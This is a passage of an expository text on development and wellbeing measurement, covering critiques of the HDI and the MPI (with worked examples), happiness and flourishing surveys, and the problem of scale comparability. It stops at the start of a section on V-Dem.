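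Ravallion proposed replacing the formula with an older family of indices by the economist Satya Chakravarty. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that these have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings, and showed how to build an index without either fault. The rival formulas differ most in what they imply a government should do next. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* reports considerable agreement between their country rankings.

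### Achievements without freedoms

The HDI measures functionings and income, and UNDP treats these as proxies for capabilities. This works well for health. Few people who could live to 80 choose to die at 50, so a short life expectancy is good evidence that people lack the freedom to live longer. The proxy is weaker for schooling, which may be compulsory or consist largely of propaganda.

The index has no proxy for political liberty. Hong Kong's life expectancy was above 85 in 2019, 2021 and 2023. In 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law under which the authorities jailed opposition politicians and closed newspapers. None of the index's four indicators measures this. UNDP replies that the HDI is a simple summary of three basic dimensions, that its reports discuss political participation separately, and that participation is hard to measure. This defence is fair, but most people who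 hear that a country has "very high human development" will not know how narrow the index is.

The HDI also uses national averages. UNDP therefore publishes an inequality-adjusted version, which lowers a country's score in each dimension according to how unequal its people are in that dimension. Nepal's score for 2023 falls from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of about 30%. The adjustment treats each dimension separately, so it does not show whether the Nepalis with the least schooling are also the poorest and die youngest. Showing this would require data on all three dimensions for the same people, as in the Alkire-Foster method for measuring poverty.

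### Asking people what they are able to do

Health economists in Britain have tried to measure capability directly with a family of questionnaires called ICECAP, designed to judge whether treatment and social care improve people's lives in ways that health measures don't detect. The adult version has five questions, about feeling settled and secure, having love and friendship, being independent, achieving things, and enjoying life. Respondents choose one of four answers to each, worded in terms of what they *can* have or are *able* to do. Researchers weight the answers using a separate survey of what the public values, then combine them into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

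In 2009 the economist Paul Anand and colleagues published results from a questionnaire based on Nussbaum's list. About a thousand adults in Britain answered questions on topics including housing, safety, friendship and freedom of expression. Capabilities from many areas of life were associated with life satisfaction, even after allowing for differences in personality. The researchers took this as evidence that people value much more than income.

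These studies show that ordinary people can answer questions about their freedoms, and that their answers are related to other things in plausible ways. However, Sen turned to capabilities partly because he distrusted reports of satisfaction, so life satisfaction is an awkward standard for checking a measure of capability. People's answers may also adapt to their circumstances. Someone who has never imagined living alone may sincerely report being completely independent. Questions about specific obstacles, such as whether a woman may visit a clinic without asking permission, are less prone to this problem than questions about independence in general.

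### The 2026 results and an index for nature

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, whereas until 2020 it had typically gained about 0.005 a year. This was the smallest gain UNDP has recorded outside the pandemic. At this pace, the world would reach the "very high" threshold around 2060 instead of around 2030. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* adds that every developing region remains below its pre-2020 path, and cites conflict, food insecurity and an unstable climate as reasons countries have struggled to recover.

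For the imaginary country above, a rise of 0.001 is equivalent to about eleven more weeks of life expectancy, and a rise of 0.005 to about a year. But 0.001 is the smallest change UNDP publishes, and it does not regard further decimal places as significant. The slowdown is large enough to be credible, but the 2060 date depends on extending one very small and imprecise number for decades.

The report also introduces a Nature Relationship Index, which grew out of a 2025 paper in *Nature*, according to the Anthroecology Lab's *The Nature Relationship Index (NRI)*. It covers 152 countries and uses six indicators to assess whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* (2026) reports average scores of 0.62 for countries with low human development, 0.57 for medium, 0.55 for high and 0.61 for very high. Poorer countries do better on climate and on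 sharing farmland with wildlife, while the richest do better on urban open space and protected habitats. The index has little statistical association with the HDI. The United States, for example, ranks 17th on the HDI and 124th on the new index (Ellis, 2026, *Why the US ranks 17th in human development*).

UNDP publishes the new score beside the HDI and does not average the two, so a country's high income cannot hide a poor score on nature. The new score is itself an average, though, and a country can easily do well on one of its indicators through legal designations alone. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *UN has scored nations based on environmental stewardship* (2026), by a researcher who worked on the index, explains how Britain came 20th despite being among the world's most nature-depleted countries. Nearly 87% of its internationally recognized biodiversity areas have protected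 status, which puts it 12th in the world for protecting habitats. Yet only 10.5% of its land is protected, and as little as 5% of its land and sea may have high-quality protection. The indicator measures how much of the recognized area has legal protection but not the condition of the wildlife there, so a government could raise its score by designating another national park without reducing sheep grazing in it.

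## The Multidimensional Poverty Index

National averages, like those in the HDI, cannot show whether the same people suffer several hardships at once. For example, two villages of ten people, Hillside and Riverside, could each have three people who are undernourished, three who never went to school and three who have no electricity. A dashboard would show 30% on every indicator for both villages, even if the same three people had all three problems in Hillside while nine people had one each in Riverside.

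Overlap between deprivations can affect which policy works best. According to the World Bank's *Beyond the dashboard*, if most children who drop out of school live in homes without electricity, connecting those homes to the grid may raise enrolment more than building classrooms. Separate surveys of schooling and electricity would not show that the same children lack both.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) counts overlapping deprivations. UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre, have published it since 2010, using a method by economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. The UN's proposed dashboard also includes an indicator of these deprivations.

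### How the Alkire-Foster method works

The method applies cutoffs in two stages. The first determines whether a person is deprived in each indicator, and the second determines how much deprivation makes someone poor. *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten indicators, their cutoffs and their weights in slightly more detail than here.

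| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any member under 70 is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | a child has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | no member has completed six years | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | a child who should be in classes 1 to 8 is not attending | 1/6 |
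| Living standards | Cooking fuel | it cooks with wood, dung, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Sanitation | it has no adequate toilet of its own | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Drinking water | safe water is lacking or a walk of 30 minutes or more, round trip | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Housing | the floor, walls or roof are of poor materials | 1/18 |
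| Living standards | Assets | it has no car and at most one item such as a phone, bicycle or refrigerator | 1/18 |

Each person's score is the sum of the weights of their household's deprivations. Anyone with a score of at least one third counts as poor. The method then calculates H, the share of people who are poor, and A, the average score among the poor. The index is their product:

MPI = H × A.

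Suppose a survey covers ten people from different households, four of whom are poor.

| Person | Household's deprivations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nutrition, years of schooling | 1/3 |
| Ben | Nutrition, school attendance, fuel, sanitation, electricity | 1/2 |
| Carla | Child mortality, years of schooling, water, housing, assets | 1/2 |
| David | Both education indicators and all six living-standards indicators | 2/3 |

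H is 4/10, or 0.4. The four scores add up to 2, so A is 2/4, or 0.5, and the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The other six people score below one third, so their scores count as zero.

Now suppose a child in Ana's household stops going to school. Ana's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2, A rises to about 0.54, and the index rises to about 0.217. H stays at 0.4 because Ana was already poor, so a government that published only H would report no change.

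A country can have a smaller share of poor people than another but a higher index. Alkire and colleagues report that 47.2% of people in Tanzania are poor, compared with 45.1% in Senegal. But poor people in Senegal have a higher average deprivation score, 50.2% compared with 46.9%, so Senegal's index is slightly higher, at 0.226 compared with 0.221.

Analysts can also break the index down by indicator to see which deprivations contribute most. *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (Alkire and Selden, 2026) compares two districts of Lesotho with almost the same index, Butha-Buthe at 0.120 and Mohale's Hoek at 0.124. Undernutrition contributes far more to poverty in Butha-Buthe, and lack of schooling contributes far more in Mohale's Hoek, so the two districts need different programmes.

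### What the 2026 rise reflects

In the 2025 edition, 1.1 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 109 countries, or 18.3%, were poor. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) puts the total at 1.2 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9%. Just over half of these poor people are children, and 616 million live in sub-Saharan Africa. Poverty also varies widely within countries. Kovesdi and Alkire's *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty* (2026) notes that 73.1% of people in Mozambique are poor, compared with only 3.9% in its capital, Maputo.

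UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) gives a like-for-like increase of 51.5 million poor people, the first increase since the index began, although the rounded totals make it look like 100 million. Of this increase, 15.8 million comes from 95 countries without a new survey, where UNDP applied the poverty rate from the last survey to updated population estimates. No survey found these additional people to be poor, and some of them may not be if poverty has fallen in their countries since the last survey.

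The remaining 35.7 million comes from the 13 countries with new surveys. UNDP attributes this part to changing poverty rates, demographic shifts and differences in the indicators each survey covered, but does not give a figure for each factor.

Nigeria had by far the largest increase. To compare years fairly, OPHI recalculates a country's surveys using only the indicators they all include. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that on this basis the number of poor Nigerians rose from 72.2 million in 2021 to 90.1 million in 2024, and the rate from 33% to 38.7%. According to Abu-bashal (2026), in *BM*, three quarters of the increase came from the higher rate and the rest from population growth. Worsening living conditions therefore account for about 13 million of the additional poor.

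Without the adjustment, the 2024 estimate is 113.3 million poor Nigerians, or 48.7% of the population. That is 23 million more than the adjusted estimate for the same year, a gap larger than the increase from 2021 to 2024. Comparing the unadjusted 2024 figure with the adjusted 2021 figure would therefore more than double the apparent rise.

There is strong evidence that poverty worsened in Nigeria, but the global increase does not show that lives got worse across the developing world. In Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan, both the number and the share of poor people fell. In Angola and Zambia, the share fell, but the population grew fast enough for the number to rise. Over longer periods, 33 of the 89 countries with trend data have halved their index in under 15 years. In Eswatini, the share of poor people fell from 38.7% to 8.0%.

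### Disputes over weights and cutoffs

Alkire and colleagues weight health, education and living standards equally because, they argue, the three are of roughly equal importance for policy. But equal weights for the dimensions have odd consequences for the indicators. The death of a child counts for 1/6, the same as having no electricity, cooking with wood and owning few possessions combined, an equivalence few parents would accept. Ravallion objected that the HDI's formula implies trade-offs its designers have to defend, and the same objection applies to the MPI.

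The World Bank has a rival measure with different weights. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes its three dimensions: money, education and infrastructure. Living on less than $3 a day has a weight of one third, which is enough by itself for someone to be counted as poor. Water, sanitation and electricity each have a weight of one ninth, twice their weight in the global MPI, and the measure does not include health.

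The two measures can classify the same family differently even when the data are accurate. A family that lives on $4 a day and has no electricity, safe water or toilet, but whose members are healthy and educated, scores 1/3 on the World Bank's measure and counts as poor. Its score on the global MPI is 1/6, too low to count as poor. A family on the same income with good services, an undernourished child and a recent child death scores zero on the World Bank's measure but counts as poor on the global MPI.

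Adding the other dimensions to income reveals hardship that income misses. On the World Bank's measure, 16.7% of people in the 100 economies covered are poor, compared with 11.2% by income alone. In South Asia the figures are 16.4% and 5.3%, a gap due largely to poor sanitation and low educational attainment.

The cutoff of one third equals the weight of one dimension, but another threshold would be just as defensible. A family with an earth floor, unsafe water, a shared toilet, a wood fire and no electricity scores 5/18, or about 28%, and does not count as poor. OPHI partly addresses this by also publishing the share of people who are "vulnerable", with scores from 20% up to the cutoff, and the share in "severe" poverty, with scores of 50% or more.

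The cutoff also affects which people a government has most reason to help if it wants to lower its index. In the worked example, ending undernutrition in Ana's original household would halve her score to 1/6. She would no longer count as poor, and the index would fall from 0.2 to about 0.167. Getting the children in David's household back to school would lower his score by the same amount, but he would still be poor, and the index would fall only to about 0.183. The index gives governments more reason to help the poorest than H does, but the largest gains still come from helping people just above the cutoff.

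The cutoffs for individual indicators raise a similar problem because they ignore how severe a deprivation is. A child slightly below the line for undernutrition counts the same as one who is starving. OPHI therefore publishes a separate measure of destitution, with more extreme cutoffs for most indicators.

The index's ordinary cutoffs are too low to detect much poverty in richer countries. Kovesdi and Alkire report that in 58 countries fewer than 10% of people are poor by this standard. A pilot study in six countries tried stricter cutoffs, such as piped water in the home and school attendance up to class 10. Poverty rates rose in the poorer countries but hardly changed in less poor regions such as Europe and Central Asia, where a useful measure might need different indicators.

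### Whether to combine the dimensions at all

A dashboard avoids such weights, which some people may find arbitrary, but it doesn't show which deprivations occur together. Analysts could show this without weights by listing how many people have each combination of deprivations, but ten yes-or-no indicators produce 1,024 combinations, too many to read for 108 countries. A shorter summary works better. For example, Lara Ibarra and colleagues report that about a quarter of the people who are poor on the World Bank's measure are deprived in all three dimensions. This figure shows how often severe hardships coincide and would be useful alongside any single index.

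Combining dimensions also limits what the index can include. To see whether the same person lacks both food and schooling, analysts generally need a single survey that covers both, so the index leaves out any subject that its main surveys do not cover. According to Kovesdi and Alkire, these include employment, the quality of education, health care, security and empowerment. A commission on global poverty led by the economist Tony Atkinson had recommended including work and personal security in an index of this kind.

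These omissions matter because the method draws on Sen's idea that poverty is a lack of freedom. A woman whose husband beats her and forbids her to leave the house may have a score of zero. If he has completed six years of school, the index does not count her as deprived in schooling even if she cannot read, because one educated member is enough for the whole household. Alkire and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each household as a unit does not reveal inequality within it. None of the ten indicators covers dignity, so the labourer ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt would not count as deprived. OPHI has studied these "missing dimensions" of poverty, but adding them to the index would require surveys in many countries to ask about them in the same way.

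Kovesdi and Alkire reviewed 152 household surveys and three cross-country datasets to see whether a broader global index was possible. They found that an index including employment and finances might be feasible for about half the world's population, but with serious comparability problems. The World Bank reports that only two indicators, educational attainment and phone ownership, appear in all four major cross-national survey collections that researchers compared.

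### Dependence on household surveys

Most of the index's data come from two programmes that interview families in low- and middle-income countries: the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) funded, and the Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, which UNICEF supports. Interviewers ask about household members and their home, and measure height and weight. The child mortality figures come from mothers' accounts of their children's births and deaths.

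Countries typically repeat these surveys about every five years, but some wait much longer. In the 2024 edition, only 56 of 112 countries had data from 2019 or later, and 17 relied on data more than ten years old. MPPN, a network of governments and organizations that work on these measures, notes that the countries without recent surveys include some of the poorest.

Incomplete surveys can also change who counts as poor. Our World in Data explains that when a survey omits an indicator, OPHI transfers that indicator's weight to the others in the same dimension. If a survey has no data on nutrition, child mortality carries the health dimension's full weight of one third. Every household that has recently lost a child then counts as poor, even if it has no other deprivation.

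In 2025 the United States ended its funding for the DHS. Kovesdi and Alkire warn that the disruption makes the future supply of comparable data uncertain. The 2026 edition of the index still included 13 new surveys, the same number as in 2025. But surveys take time to reach the index. All but one of those added in 2025 dated from 2022 or 2023, and four of them, from Bangladesh, Jordan, Lesotho and Senegal, were DHS surveys. Any gap left by cancelled fieldwork would probably appear from about 2027.

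The index could still produce a global total even then, because it keeps using each country's last survey. More and more of that total would come from multiplying old poverty rates by new population estimates, as the 15.8 million people added in 2026 already did. A famine or a successful school-building programme would not affect a country's rate until someone surveyed it again.

The latest edition of the World Bank's measure, by contrast, excludes surveys from before 2020. Its coverage fell from 113 economies to 100, partly because fewer recent surveys were available. The cutoff keeps the figures more current but leaves out about a third of the world's population, including China.

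Statistical methods can fill some of the gaps in survey data. *Fusing Data Sources to Measure Multidimensional Poverty* (Brunckhorst, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how deprivations overlap by combining figures from separate surveys. In tests that simulated typical data gaps in 571 household surveys from 112 countries, the method predicted poverty accurately. It could help because, according to the World Bank's *Measuring multidimensional poverty in countries with incomplete data*, single indicators cover at least 85% of the world's population, but the Bank can calculate its combined measure for only two thirds. The method still needs recent surveys of each subject, so it cannot replace surveys that have been discontinued.

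## Life satisfaction and the Global Flourishing Study

A family can have a solid floor, clean water and years of schooling and still be miserable, and neither the HDI nor the MPI would show it. Two large surveys, both using Gallup interviews, address this by asking people how their lives are going, but they rank countries very differently. Nordic countries rank near the top of the World Happiness Report, which uses one question about life as a whole, while Indonesia ranks first in the Global Flourishing Study, which uses twelve questions.

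### One question about a ladder

Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible) and to say which step they are on now. Researchers call this question Cantril's ladder, after the psychologist who devised it. Gallup asks about 1,000 people a year in each country, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by their three-year averages.

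Finland ranked first for the ninth year in a row in the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Wellbeing Research Centre, 2026), with an average of 7.764. The ranking appears in the chapter *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026). Iceland, Denmark, Costa Rica, Sweden and Norway come next, and Afghanistan is last of 147 countries, at 1.45. Differences between countries ranked next to each other are often too small to mean much. Less than one point separates the top twenty, and for several countries in the middle the margin of error covers more than 25 ranks.

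Helliwell and colleagues use six factors to explain people's answers: GDP per person, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom, generosity and corruption. These factors are not used to calculate the ranking, although many readers think it is a composite index of them. The six account for about three quarters of the variation in national averages. In the equation, a doubling of GDP per person goes with a rise of about 0.2 points on the ladder, as does a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of people who have someone to count on. Cause and effect may run both ways, since happier people may also find it easier to make friends.

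Helliwell and colleagues prefer the ladder to an index because an index would reflect their own judgement about what to include, whereas the ladder lets each respondent decide. This avoids the disputes over weights that surround the HDI and the MPI. But respondents still weigh health against money, and nobody can see how they do it. People with adaptive preferences may also rate a hard life highly.

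### Twelve questions in 22 countries

Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard and Byron Johnson of Baylor University lead the Global Flourishing Study. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson et al., 2025) reports the first wave of results, from 202,898 people whom Gallup surveyed mainly in 2023. The national samples range from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States, and no low-income country takes part. The researchers plan to survey the same people every year for five years, which the World Poll does not do. Mainland China has since joined, bringing the total to more than 207,000 people, according to the Harvard Chan School's *Measuring a life well lived*.

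Respondents give a number from 0 to 10 for each of these items.

| Domain | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole | How happy they usually feel |
| Health | Physical health | Mental health |
| Meaning | Whether what they do is worthwhile | Whether they understand their purpose in life |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good | Whether they can always give up some happiness now for more later |
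| Relationships | Contentment with friendships and relationships | Whether relationships are as satisfying as they want |
| Security | How often they worry about monthly expenses | How often they worry about safety, food or housing |

A person's score is the average of the twelve numbers. Indonesia has the highest national average, 8.10, followed by Israel (7.87), the Philippines (7.71) and Mexico (7.64). Japan is last at 5.89, below Turkey (6.32) and the United Kingdom (6.79). Only 0.13 points separate Argentina in tenth place from Germany in seventeenth.

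VanderWeele and colleagues define flourishing broadly enough to include a person's community and surroundings. They left community and surroundings out of the index because cultures agree less about what makes a good community or government than about what makes a good individual life. A high score therefore means that people think their own lives are going well, but it is weak evidence that their country's communities and government are working well.

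### Why the rankings differ

Part of the explanation is that Finland, Iceland, Denmark, Norway and Costa Rica are not in the Global Flourishing Study. Sweden is, and *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025) reports that it ranks second of the 22 countries on the ladder but 19th on meaning. It ranks 13th on the full index, and would rank 18th without the two questions about security.

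Like Sweden, other rich countries tend to score well on the ladder and on financial security, while middle-income countries tend to report more meaning, better relationships and better character. Those three domains make up half of the flourishing index. Researchers who think financial security matters more could give it more weight, which would move Sweden up again.

Country rankings in the World Poll also depend on which question is asked. Besides the ladder question, Gallup asks whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves or learned something interesting the day before. Six of the ten countries with the most positive answers are in Latin America, and only one is in Western Europe. GDP per person helps predict a country's position on the ladder but not how often its people report these positive experiences.

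However, asking about many sides of life does not always favor middle-income countries. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* used a different flourishing index for 162 countries between 2009 and 2019, and New Zealand, Ireland and Australia ranked highest. Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, the top three on the ladder, came 13th, 22nd and 12th. Two flourishing indices can favor different kinds of country because their designers chose different questions.

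The character questions are the easiest to doubt. In one, people rate how true it is that "I always act to promote good in all circumstances". A boastful person might choose 10 where a modest or scrupulous one would hesitate. Answers about specific behaviour are a useful check, and they partly support the index. Of the 22 countries, Indonesia had the highest reported rate of giving to charity and Japan the lowest, but helping strangers was one of Indonesia's weaker results.

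VanderWeele thinks religious communities may explain some of the gap between rich and middle-income countries. People who attend services more than once a week average 7.67 on the index, compared with 6.86 for those who never attend. Attendance may not cause the difference, since people with good health and many friends may find it easier to attend.

### What the ladder brings to mind

If the picture of a ladder makes people think about status, that may be why rich countries score well on it. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does by randomly assigning 1,581 adults in the United Kingdom to five versions of the question. The first was the standard ladder, the second removed the ladder, and the third also removed the description of the scale as running from bottom to top. The last two also had no ladder,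 and asked about either the happiest life or the most harmonious life instead of the best possible one. Participants then described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them and said which level they would prefer.

In the standard version, 17.3% of the words people used for the top concerned power or money. This fell to 11.3% without the ladder and to 7.0% when the words "bottom" and "top" were also removed. For the most harmonious life, it was about 5%. Without the ladder, people also mentioned financial security more and being rich less.

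On the standard ladder, people preferred an average level of 8.4, compared with 8.9 without the ladder, and fewer than a third wanted a 10. This is strange if 10 means the best life they can imagine. Some may have taken the top step to mean a life of wealth and rank that they did not want.

The experiment shows that the wording changes what people think about. It does not show that the ladder measures only status, since most of the words had nothing to do with power or money. It covered only one country, and people elsewhere may associate ladders with other things.

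Participants in the Global Flourishing Study answered both the ladder question and a plainer one: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*. In all 22 countries, life satisfaction had a higher average correlation with the other eleven flourishing questions than the ladder did. The difference ranged from 0.026 in Israel to 0.130 in the Philippines. They argue that life satisfaction is the better single question, and that using it would probably change the World Happiness Report's rankings considerably.

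The ladder picture cannot explain this result, because interviewers in the Global Flourishing Study also reminded people of the ladder before asking about life satisfaction and the other topics. Padgett and colleagues had expected the ladder to be more closely related than life satisfaction to worries about money, but the reverse was true in 14 of the 22 countries. The test also shows only which question better matches one list of things that matter in life, a weakness that Alexandrova and Haybron found in other correlations between wellbeing questionnaires.

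### Whether young people are doing worse

Across the 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study, average flourishing is about 7.0 for every age group from 18 to 49, then rises to 7.36 among people aged 80 and over. Earlier research had usually found a U-shape instead, with life satisfaction high in youth, lower in middle age and higher again later. The U-shape still appears in India, Egypt, Kenya and Japan, while scores mostly fall with age in Poland and Tanzania. VanderWeele and colleagues conclude that young people are not doing as well as they used to.

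The World Happiness Report, which has data going back to 2006, supports this conclusion for only part of the world. Under-25s rate their lives higher now than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their average rating has fallen by 0.86 points, a very large drop on this scale. Young people's ratings have also fallen in Western Europe.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Meaning, character and relationships, which tend to improve with age, make up half of the flourishing index. One wave of interviews also cannot show whether today's young people are going through a difficult stage of life or belong to a generation that will stay less happy. Interviewing the same people again over five years will help to separate these explanations, although five years is only a small part of a person's life.

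### How relabelling can reverse a ranking

Both surveys average people's answers, which assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that many results in happiness research depend on this assumption.

Suppose a survey offers three answers, "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", usually numbered 1, 2 and 3. In group A, everyone chooses the middle answer. In group B, half choose the lowest and half the highest.

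| Numbers for the three answers | Average in group A | Average in group B | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 1, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 | A |

Scoring "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" as 1, 2 and 5 keeps the answers in the right order, and so does scoring them as 1, 4 and 5. Under the first scoring, the gain from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is three times as large as the gain from "not too happy" to "pretty happy". Under the second it is only a third as large, and the survey answers cannot show which scoring is right.

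Economists often try to avoid the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, then estimating the curve's mean, μ, and variance, σ². Bond and Lang show that this gives a secure ranking only if the variances are exactly equal. If h is a person's happiness on the bell-curve scale, then e^(ch), for any positive c, puts everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The group's average on the stretched scale is

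e^(cμ + c²σ²/2),

so two groups tie when

c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

For example, a group with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1 is ahead of a group with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.2 when c is below 1, and behind it when c is above 1. At c = 1, happiness would still be more evenly spread than incomes are in the United States, so the reversal does not require a bizarre scale. If the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the order instead.

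Bond and Lang applied such transformations to a survey of 59 countries from 2010–2014. When they stretched the top of the scale until happiness was about as skewed as American wealth, Nigeria ranked as the happiest country. When they stretched the bottom by the same amount, Nigeria ranked as the least happy, and Sweden moved from 24th to 5th. In European data, Danish men became steadily happier with age on one scale and steadily less happy on another. Policy conclusions also changed. Assuming happiness followed a bell curve, one extra percentage point of unemployment reduced happiness as much as 1.7 points of inflation, but stretching the top slightly made a point of each equally harmful.

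### Replies to the scale objection

The most direct reply is to find out how people use the scales. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ran experiments and found that people treat the steps between points on a scale as only mildly unequal. They also reanalysed 72 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals. About 60% of the results can change direction if the points can be renumbered in any way that preserves their order, but only about 20% can if the steps are no more unequal than the experiments suggest.

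Kaiser and Lepinteur also give a test for whether a result can reverse. The researcher compares the share of each group that falls below each possible cut in the scale. Group B has a larger share than group A at the lowest answer (50% against none), but a smaller share at the lowest two combined (50% against 100%), so relabelling the answers can reverse their ranking. If one group did better at every cut, no relabelling could put it behind. Finland almost certainly does better than Afghanistan at every cut, given a gap of more than six points on the ladder, but the same may well not hold for countries close together in the ranking.

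Surveys quite reliably show that unemployment lowers wellbeing and that income raises it, but the sizes of these effects are less certain. The estimated income needed to make up for unemployment can vary tenfold under different plausible assumptions about the scale. This weakens Helliwell and colleagues' case for using life evaluations to settle trade-offs between policies. It also affects the proposal, described with the UN dashboard, to derive an index's weights from life satisfaction.

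Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's satisfaction ratings predict what they do. They used about 700,000 yearly survey records from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, in which people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. The lower the rating, the more likely people were to move house, separate, change jobs or go to hospital in the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted the event better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education and employment. Some of the margins were tiny, but a meaningless number would have predicted much less well. The relationship was also nearly linear, so a drop from 8 to 7 raised the chance of leaving a home, partner or job by roughly as much as a drop from 5 to 4.

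This is good evidence that the numbers carry real information, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal. A straight-line relationship between answers and actions shows equal steps only if actions also rise in a straight line with unhappiness. Kaiser and Oswald also followed changes within each person's life, so their results do not show that a 7 from a Swede means the same as a 7 from an Indonesian. They tested satisfaction with particular parts of life, not the ladder, and only in three rich countries.

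Other economists have changed the statistics. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes comparing each group's median, the answer given by the person in the middle, because medians stay in the same order however the steps are numbered. But a median can stay the same while the most miserable tenth of a population becomes much worse off. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) finds that researchers can still use ordinary regressions to learn about what makes people happier, but not to rank groups by average happiness.

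Adding more questions does not remove the problem. In an interview with Paul (2019), Bond called a single summary score "seductive" and said it was better to use measures that take many things into account. But the flourishing index averages twelve scales, and each may have unequal steps.

Bhutan's official Gross National Happiness index uses thresholds instead of averages. The government surveys people about nine areas of life, including health, time use, culture and living standards, and sets a sufficient level for each indicator. A person who has enough in about two thirds of the weighted indicators counts as happy, under an adapted version of the Alkire-Foster method. Renumbering the steps of the answer scale would not change who is above a threshold, but moving the threshold would. If "pretty happy" is sufficient, all of group A and half of group B pass. If only "very happy" is sufficient,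 half of group B passes and nobody in group A does.

### Whether a 7 means the same to everyone

Relabelling would be a problem even if everyone used the scale the same way. People may also use it differently, so that one person gives a life a 7 and another would give the same life a 5. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* says that economists effectively gave up on measuring or comparing feelings, and that their interest returned only in the 1970s.

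Translation is one source of difference between countries' scores. If a language's closest word for "satisfied" or "purpose" is stronger than the English one, fewer people will choose a high number. Customs about modesty or complaint can have the same effect. VanderWeele and colleagues therefore ask readers not to treat their list of averages as a ranking, adding that interviews took place at different times of year and by different methods. Helliwell and colleagues find that Latin Americans place themselves about half a point higher on the ladder than the six factors predict, and East Asians slightly lower. Family life may explain the Latin American result, and habits of answering may explain some of the East Asian one.

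Researchers can test some of these explanations. Avoiding the ends of a scale cannot fully explain Japan's low scores, because Japan also scores low on yes-or-no questions. Researchers can also check whether answers to different questions are related in the same way everywhere. In Hong Kong, life satisfaction has an average correlation of 0.72 with the other flourishing questions, compared with 0.24 in Kenya. The parts of life may be more separate in Kenya, or people in Hong Kong may tend to give similar numbers from one question to the next. Either way, the same average score may describe quite different lives in the two places.

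People can also change how they use the scale over time. Suppose a woman rates her life 7 when she is 30. At 40, after years of caring for a sick parent, she again says 7, but she now thinks her life at 30 deserved a 9. Her answers are the same even though, by her present standard, her life has got worse. A country's standards could shift in a similar way as people grow richer or see more of how others live.

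Bond and Lang used European surveys with four answer options to test whether people change how they use the happiness scale. Assuming that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one, they rejected the idea that people use the scale in the same way at all ages or in all years. The main American survey has only three answer options, too few for this test. That limitation matters for the Easterlin paradox, the finding that Americans have become much richer since the 1970s but do not report being happier. More money may have done little for them, or they may now expect more from life before they call themselves "very happy". The American answers fit both explanations.

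Changes in how interviewers reach people can also distort a trend. In 2020 the pandemic forced Gallup to switch from in-person interviews to telephone calls in some regions, and the recorded share of people with mobile internet jumped there. It did not jump in Western Europe or in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where Gallup had always used the telephone. If the switch changed who took part, it could have affected the ladder averages too. The Global Flourishing Study reduces this problem by returning to the same people, but comparing their answers over time still requires assuming that each person means the same thing by a 7 from one year to the next.

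## V-Dem and the measurement of democracy

The HDI, the MPI and the proposed UN dashboard all leave out elections, courts and the press. Official statistics on these subjects are scarce, and a government that jails journalists can't be relied on to report accurately on press freedom. Researchers therefore rely largely on *expert coding*, in which specialists use their judgement to score a country on set questions. The largest project of this kind is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Two experts who agree about the facts may still choose different numbers, a problem V-Dem shares with surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10.

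### How V-Dem turns answers into scores

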